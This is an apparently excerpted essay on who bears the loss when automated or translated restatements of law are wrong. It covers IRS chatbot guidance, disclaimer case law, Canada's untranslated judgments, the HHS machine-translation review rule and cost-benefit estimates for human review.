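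Cauble (2025), in *Exceptional Cases*, retells an example from a book by Blank and Osofsky. A recent graduate with a job at a large company asks the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant whether the cost of an MBA is deductible, and the answer is more generous than the law. If the graduate claims the deduction, the IRS can still demand the tax.

The US Supreme Court explained one reason for this in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with a disability pension, asked Navy staff how much he could earn without losing it. They told him an outdated rule. He took on extra work, exceeded the current limit and lost six months of payments. The Court held that judges could not award him public money without a statute authorizing the payment, even though government employees had misinformed him.

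If wrong advice bound the government, an employee could in effect change a statute by misdescribing it. Two people with identical incomes could also owe different amounts of tax because they asked different employees. These are good reasons not to let a leaflet override the law, but they don't justify making the reader bear the whole loss from the agency's mistake.

There are exceptions. A taxpayer can pay the IRS for a private letter ruling, a written decision on the taxpayer's own facts that the agency generally has to honour. The IRS must also cancel a penalty caused by its incorrect written advice if the taxpayer asked for the advice in writing and supplied accurate information. Answers from an online tool generally do not qualify. The EU's Court of Justice let two Romanian companies keep public money after a translation error, but they had relied on the official text of a regulation,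 not informal advice.

#### Relief from penalties

The tax procedure blog Procedurally Taxing summarizes three proposals by Blank and Osofsky. They want the government to keep automated guidance from widening the gap in access to legal advice between high- and low-income people, to review such guidance more thoroughly, and to exempt people from certain penalties if they relied on it to their detriment. The first proposal addresses the current unfairness that someone who can afford a private ruling gets an answer that binds the IRS, while someone who uses the free tool does not.

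The third proposal, described in a Jotwell review, would let taxpayers cite the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant as a defence to penalties. Suppose a taxpayer wrongly deducts $10,000 because of the tool and pays tax at 22%. They owe another $2,200 in tax, and a 20% penalty would add $440. The proposal would remove the $440 but not the $2,200 or the interest. This seems a reasonable compromise, because the taxpayer pays what the law requires but isn't punished for believing the IRS.

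Penalty relief doesn't help people whom the tool misleads into paying too much tax. TaxProf Blog's *Exceptional Cases* (2025) describes another example, in which the tool tells someone that they can't deduct the cost of a home health aide, although their unusual circumstances arguably allow it. Blank and Osofsky suspect that the IRS designed the answer to be correct for most taxpayers. Someone who believes it overpays and has no penalty to cancel. They could ask for a refund only if they discovered the mistake before the deadline.

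American taxpayers can also avoid some penalties by showing that they had reasonable cause for an error, for example because they relied on a qualified adviser. Gray Reed's *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (2025) discusses a case in which a car auction company blamed its software. The US Tax Court rejected the IRS's claim that a software malfunction could never be reasonable cause, but the company lost because it could not prove the software was at fault. It is unclear whether taxpayers would have the same protection if they relied on an accountant who had relied on AI.

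### When disclaimers work

English translations of Swiss statutes carry a notice that they have no legal force. This settles which text binds readers, but not necessarily who is liable if a translation is careless and someone relies on it. Courts have disagreed about how far a warning, or a chance to check the source, protects a company from liability.

| Case | What the company relied on | Did it help? |
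|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | A link to the correct policy | No, customers need not check one page against another |
| Hamm | Consumers' supposed knowledge that chatbots make mistakes | No, many people trust computer-generated answers |
| Munich | Links to the source pages | No, the summary was complete in itself and contained no warning |
| *Walters* | Repeated warnings about errors | Yes, the reader also had specific reasons for doubt |
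| Hangzhou | Warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and on screen | Yes, together with reasonable technical precautions |

Warnings seem to work best when users see them alongside the answer and have other reasons to doubt it. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that Riehl, the ChatGPT user in *Walters*, knew that his version's information stopped before the lawsuit began. Few people who ask a chatbot about their insurance have a similar reason to doubt its answer.

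Warnings protect a provider less when they contradict the purpose of the service. Google argued in Munich that users know they must check AI summaries. The court replied that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link. Schneier and Sanders (2026) welcome the ruling as a form of accountability in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* The court in Hamm similarly doubted that Aesthetify would have installed a chatbot if it thought customers would distrust the answers.

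The reader's ability to check the restatement also matters. "Consult the original" is useful advice to a lawyer who reads German, but not to someone who needed the translation because they can't. A warning that identifies the missing exception and the clause containing it is more useful to both.

A business can't always exclude liability with a disclaimer. In the United Kingdom, for example, a term that excludes liability for financial loss caused by negligence must be reasonable, or fair if the other party is a consumer.

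Governments, by contrast, often need no disclaimer to avoid liability. In Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, Cauble criticizes the lack of clear disclaimers on informal government guidance. Such disclaimers would mainly help readers, who might otherwise assume that an official answer is binding and seek no further advice.

### When nobody is liable

If no defendant is liable, the reader bears the loss. Suppose the customer had asked a general chatbot, instead of the insurer's, how long they had to report the theft. The insurer did not publish the wrong answer, the developer displayed a warning, and the customer never consulted a professional. The customer loses $10,000, and the insurer keeps money it would have had to pay if the chatbot had given the correct deadline.

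A valid claim may also cost too much to pursue. New Law Journal notes that because an AI system is not a legal person, claimants in England have to show that a developer, an operator or the company that deployed the system is liable. That could mean investigating several companies to recover a few hundred pounds. Moffatt could pursue a claim for C$880 partly because the tribunal charged C$125 and did not require a lawyer.

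A publisher can avoid disputes over liability by promising to honour its own restatements. If one customer in 10,000 loses a $10,000 claim because an insurer's chatbot misstated the policy, paying those claims would cost the insurer an average of $1 per customer. The insurer can add that to its premiums, whereas the customer would bear the $10,000 alone. The promise would also give the insurer a financial reason to find the chatbot's mistakes.

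## How much change of meaning is tolerable?

An insurer that promises to honour what its leaflets say can work out what each mistake costs. Most publishers make no such promise, so they have to decide in advance how much change of meaning to accept and how much to spend on preventing it.

How much change is tolerable depends mainly on what readers will do with the text. If a summary of a judgment omits an exception, it matters little to a casual reader, but someone who relies on the summary to decide whether to appeal could lose the appeal. The table compares four uses.

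| Use | Who relies on it | Can they check the original? | Can anyone undo an error? | Who usually bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding text | Everyone the law covers | This is the original, though other language versions may exist | Yes, but often years later | The state or the reader, depending on the court |
| Translated judgment | Lawyers, judges and people with similar cases | Usually, if they read the language | Yes, until a court decides another case on it | The person whose case it affects |
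| Official guidance | The public | Yes, but few do | The agency can fix the text, but not always a missed deadline | The reader |
| Private explanation | One person | Only if they have the original and can read it | Only if someone notices | The reader |

When a restatement becomes law, as in a plain-language rewrite or an EU language version, lawmakers should accept no unintended change of meaning that they know about. They will still miss some, so they need a way to find and repair mistakes, such as New Zealand's Rewrite Advisory Panel. A legislature that has no such process should probably not rewrite a workable statute.

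A translated judgment can be clumsy without misleading anyone, but it has to be right about who won and what the court ordered. It also has to state the rule the court applied correctly, including its conditions, because lawyers will use that rule in other cases.

Official guidance can omit the details of an exception as long as readers learn that the exception exists. Wrong deadlines, amounts and conditions are not tolerable, because people act on official information without checking it and usually bear the loss themselves. An error that makes readers give up is especially harmful, since they never contact anyone who could correct it. A leaflet can reduce this risk by adding, "If you have missed the deadline, contact us anyway."

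A chatbot's explanation of a lease has the lowest legal status of the four, but it can leave its reader the most exposed. Someone who knows better will eventually see a mistake in a public leaflet, while only the tenant sees the chatbot's answer. A fair amount of change in meaning is tolerable if the tenant wants to learn what a term means or prepare questions for a lawyer, but hardly any if the tenant is deciding whether to sign, move out or let a deadline pass. The developer can't always tell how the tenant will use the answer, so the tenant needs to check the clause itself before acting. A tenant who can't read the language of the lease needs help from someone who can.

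### Does multilingual law show that drift is harmless?

EU and Canadian laws have differed between languages for decades, and both legal systems still work because every official version is binding and judges can reconcile them. This doesn't show that law can tolerate as much drift in a model's restatement, which isn't binding. If the restatement conflicts with the law, the law prevails, and anyone who relied on the restatement is exposed.

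The two Romanian companies that kept their pandemic aid had relied on a mistranslation in the Official Journal. If the official Romanian text had been correct and a chatbot had misstated it, they would probably have had to repay the money.

A difference between official versions is also evidence about the law. In *Tupper*, the house-breaking case, the Supreme Court of Canada used the French version to help choose between two readings of the English, because Parliament had enacted both texts. But a chatbot's paraphrase of an ambiguous clause shows only what wording the model was likely to produce.

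Errors in official versions are also easier to discover. The official version gave every Dutch farmer the same word for "tether", so a single prosecution exposed the problem for all of them. A chatbot might give each of a thousand tenants a different explanation, and finding a mistake in one would not correct the others.

Some lessons do carry over. The Court of Justice won't interpret one language version in isolation, and someone using a model to restate EU law can likewise give it several versions and ask where they differ. A model given the Dutch and French texts of the calves directive could have flagged "chain" as suspicious. The EU's advice to report an ambiguity rather than quietly resolve it applies equally to a chatbot. Sullivan's argument that the state should bear the consequences of its drafting mistakes also seems to apply to official leaflets, at least when the alternative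 is to punish someone for believing one.

Multilingual law also shows that a standard of zero errors is unrealistic, since even the EU's lawyer-linguists miss some. The EU can tolerate this because courts and corrigenda deal with the errors that emerge. A publisher of machine restatements has to create its own way of finding and correcting errors.

### Is an imperfect text better than none?

On a strict view, nobody should publish a machine restatement of law until a qualified person has checked it. *AI is not the panacea to translate court rulings*, an article in the Canadian Bar Association's magazine *National*, describes a trial in which the Supreme Court of Canada's registry machine-translated several decisions and found errors and inconsistencies. An official there worried that poor translations could undermine confidence in the courts. McLaren, who studied Canada's bilingual legislation,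 adds that even the status of such a translation would be in doubt without a final human check.

The trial predates current models, so it is weak evidence of how many errors a court would find today. A better argument for the strict view is that the people who need a translation usually can't tell when it is wrong. That argument holds even if errors are rare. Supporters of this view can also argue that governments may stop paying for a better translation once a free machine version exists. The planned cuts at Canada's Translation Bureau make that fear reasonable.

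Supporters of access reply that the realistic alternative is often no translation at all. Until 2025, Belgium's highest ordinary court, the Court of Cassation, translated all its judgments in full. It now translates only summaries and keywords between Dutch and French, unless the chamber concerned asks for more, according to The Brussels Times' *Court suspends the full translation of all its judgments* (2026). The court describes this as a temporary measure to deal with a chronic backlog.

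A French-speaking lawyer who needs the full reasoning of a Dutch judgment can read it in Dutch, pay a translator or paste it into a chatbot. Many will presumably use the chatbot. Unreviewed translations therefore still enter legal work despite the suspension, but each lawyer makes one privately, where the court can't correct it. If the court published a clearly labelled machine translation next to the original, one lawyer's correction could help the next. But readers might trust the translation more because it came from the court.

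#### Canada's 6,000 untranslated judgments

The Supreme Court of Canada issued roughly 6,000 judgments from 1877 to 1969, each essentially in one language, usually English. It began posting scans of them on its website in 2019. Canada's Commissioner of Official Languages concluded in September 2024 that everything on the site had to be in both English and French. An advocacy group, Droits collectifs Québec, sued the court's registry that November. The court then removed the old judgments and referred readers to other databases.

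Translating the whole archive, about 30 million words, would cost between C$62.6 million and C$68.9 million, or more than C$10,000 per judgment, according to *“Non”: Federal Court Refuses a $68.9 Million Translation Bill* (2026), a law firm's account of the case. The Chief Justice had earlier spoken of C$10 million to C$20 million for about a hundred translators working for ten years. That would have paid each translator at most C$20,000 a year, so the estimate of more than C$60 million is more plausible.

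The Federal Court dismissed the lawsuit in 2026. It held that the Official Languages Act has specific rules for judgments, which apply instead of the Act's general rules on communicating with the public and do not cover judgments from before the Act. It also reasoned that scanning a document does not create a new one. The court therefore decided whether the registry had to translate the judgments, but not how accurate a translation would have to be.

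During the dispute, the court began translating a few of the judgments. French speakers still had no translation of the rest, and nobody could read the originals of those on the court's site anymore. In National's *Translation turmoil at the Supreme Court*, Emmett Macfarlane, a professor who studies the court, calls the removal unfortunate and unnecessary. The practical loss was limited because the judgments are still available elsewhere.

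A machine could translate the archive quickly. By June 2026, federal employees had put ten times as many words as it contains through GCtranslate. Most of the cost would come from checking the translation. In the Hong Kong study of court translation, a machine draft with human editing cost about a third as much as a human translation. If that ratio held in Canada, which is far from certain, a checked translation of the archive would still cost more than C$20 million.

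The court has chosen to translate only the most important judgments. Schmitz (2025), in *Expert panel recommends 24 pre-1970 Supreme Court precedents for priority translation*, explains how seven jurists selected them. They started with the 373 old judgments, about 6% of the archive, that courts and lawyers cited most or the public consulted most, and recommended 24. The translations will not be official, because the judges who decided the cases have died and can't approve them.

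At the average cost per judgment, translating the 24 would cost roughly C$250,000 to C$275,000, and all 373 about C$4 million, though important judgments may be longer than most. The court could reasonably pay for human-reviewed translations of the 373 and publish labelled machine translations of the rest beside the originals. One lawyer interviewed by National mentions a workers' compensation judgment from 1904 that no court has cited in 120 years, and an imperfect French version of it would do little harm.

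The campaigners might not object to the machine drafts. Étienne-Alexis Boucher, who runs Droits collectifs Québec, accepts AI as an aid but insists that a person approve the final version so that it can be official. The harder disagreement is over whether French speakers should have to accept unofficial translations when the English is official.

#### When no text is safer

An imperfect text is better than none for readers who would otherwise guess or give up, but it can be worse than none for those who would otherwise ask for help. For example, a tenant who can't read an eviction notice may take it to a neighbour or a legal clinic, but would have no obvious reason to do so if given a fluent translation with the wrong deadline.

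The case for access is therefore strongest for texts that people read to learn about the law and weakest for notices that require them to act by a deadline.

### The US rule on machine translation in health care

One American regulation allows machine translation but requires human review when an error could do serious harm. It implements section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs, including on the basis of national origin. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the current version in 2024. It applies to HHS's own programs and to organizations, such as hospitals, that receive federal health funding.

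Under the regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation if any of these conditions applies:

- The text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

HHS's *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter to health organizations, explains that a qualified translator must be able to translate "without changes, omissions, or additions". In an emergency, a paramedic may use machine translation while someone finds an interpreter, but a qualified translator must check the translation afterwards. When the rule doesn't require this check, HHS advises organizations to warn patients that the translation may contain errors.

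When HHS consulted the public, some people wanted a human to check every machine translation, while insurers and other providers saw the technology as a way to cut costs. One commenter described a state health department's website on which "the vaccine is not required" had become "the vaccine is not necessary" in Spanish. A Spanish speaker could have concluded that nobody needed the vaccine, when the English meant that it was not mandatory.

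Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* reports that HHS reviewed earlier research and found that every study reported error rates too high for use in health care. Those studies are now out of date. Better models weaken the case for checking everything, but they have less effect on the case for a rule that focuses on texts where even a rare error matters.

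#### Its status in 2026

The requirement was still in the regulations on 20 July 2026. In October 2025, a federal court struck down only the parts of the 2024 rule that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the other protections, including those based on national origin.

In July 2026, HHS stopped treating unintended discriminatory effects as violations of its rules under Title VI, an older civil rights law. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that the change is limited to Title VI, so it doesn't repeal the review requirement. The change may still signal weaker enforcement, because mistranslations are rarely deliberate.

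#### Could the same rule work for law?

The rule's main strength is that it accounts for what could happen to the reader. Canada's notice on GCtranslate, by contrast, could let an email about a grievance deadline go unchecked.

Publishers of legal restatements would have difficulty with the third condition. Nearly every statute contains complex or technical language, so the rule, applied literally, would require a human to review almost every translation of law. The rule also covers only translation, so if a hospital used a model to simplify its English billing policy and the model dropped an exception, the rule would not require anyone to check the result.

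An insurer could adapt the rule by applying it to parts of a text. In the theft leaflet, a qualified person would check the deadline, the amounts and the exceptions against the policy, while the description of how the claims team works could appear with a warning.

### Comparing the cost of review with the harm

A publisher with a limited budget can estimate how much harm a review would prevent:

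> harm prevented = chance of a serious error × share of such errors the reviewer catches × readers harmed × loss per reader

Suppose an insurer has machine translations of its theft leaflet in three languages, and reviewing each would cost $600. The numbers here are invented. A reviewer catches 75% of serious errors. A leaflet with such an error causes one reader in 200 to lose $1,000. Errors are most likely in the language with the fewest readers, because the model learned from less text in it.

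| Translation | Readers | Chance of a serious error | Harm prevented | Worth $600? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large language | 20,000 | 10% | $7,500 | Yes |
| Medium language | 2,000 | 10% | $750 | Yes |
| Small language | 300 | 30% | $337.50 | No |

For the medium language, for example, an error would harm ten readers and cost them $10,000 in total, which multiplied by 10% and 75% gives $750. The calculation helps the insurer see that the large language deserves attention first, but it can be badly wrong in other respects.

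#### Whose losses count

The result depends on whose losses the publisher includes. When an error keeps a customer from filing a valid claim, the customer loses $1,000 and the insurer saves $1,000. An insurer that counted only its own costs might count the error as a gain.

The European Commission's *Quantifying Quality Costs and the Cost of Poor Quality in Translation* (2012) found that readers or officials requested corrections to about 0.2% of the relevant translations from 2009 and 2010. Using assumed salaries, it estimated that handling each request cost the translation service less than €1,000. Spending five more minutes checking each of the 79,000 translations made in 2010 would have cost about €400,000 and still not prevented every error. The study concluded that the extra checking would bring no net financial gain, but its figures left out readers' losses.

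That may be right for the translation service's budget, but the sum does not include a trader's fine or a farmer's legal costs. The study does describe the costs to people outside the institutions as hard to quantify and probably considerable, and it discusses legal certainty separately.

#### Errors that readers can't notice

In the invented example, the calculation leaves the worst translation unchecked. Each reader of the small-language leaflet faces three times the expected loss of the other readers, but there are too few of them to justify the $600. These readers may also have fewer other sources to compare the leaflet with.

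Complaints can make this worse by misleading the insurer about where the errors are. Suppose a mistake in the English leaflet harms ten customers and eight complain, while a mistake in a translation harms 40 and two complain. If the insurer relied on complaints, it would think the English leaflet was four times as harmful, when the translation had harmed four times as many people. Testing a sample of each translation would give a better estimate, because it doesn't depend on readers noticing the error.

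#### Rare but severe errors

Suppose a housing agency sends out 10,000 machine-translated eviction letters, and one in 1,000 gives the wrong deadline for an appeal. Each error causes a household to lose its home, which the agency values at $50,000, so the expected harm is $50 per letter. Suppose also that a review costs $60 per letter and would catch every error. The agency would still come out $100,000 ahead on paper by sending the letters unchecked, although ten households would lose their homes.

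Few people would accept that result, and the agency should not treat it as precise. The $50,000 is a guess about what losing a home means to a family, and a value just over $60,000 would reverse the decision. The formula also gives a $50,000 loss to one household the same weight as a $5 loss to each of 10,000, although most people could absorb the $5.

The agency is also unlikely to know that the error rate is one in 1,000. By the same calculation as for the Quebec court's translator, finding no errors in 299 randomly chosen letters would show only that the rate was below 1%. At a rate of 1%, the expected harm would be $500 per letter, more than eight times the cost of a review. To show that the rate was below one in 1,000, the agency would have to review about 3,000 letters, almost a third of the total, without finding an error.

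Some texts are better left out of the calculation. A qualified person should check anything that could lead to a reader losing their home, their liberty, their right to stay in a country or their only chance to appeal. The calculation can then guide spending on the remaining texts, as long as it includes readers' losses.

The insurer could also set one budget for all its leaflets. Reviewing all three translations would cost $1,800 and prevent about $8,590 in expected harm. The last $600 would prevent only $337.50 of that harm, so it is not justified on cost alone. Spending it anyway would mean treating customers in smaller groups the same as those in larger ones, as the EU does whenever it translates a regulation into Maltese.
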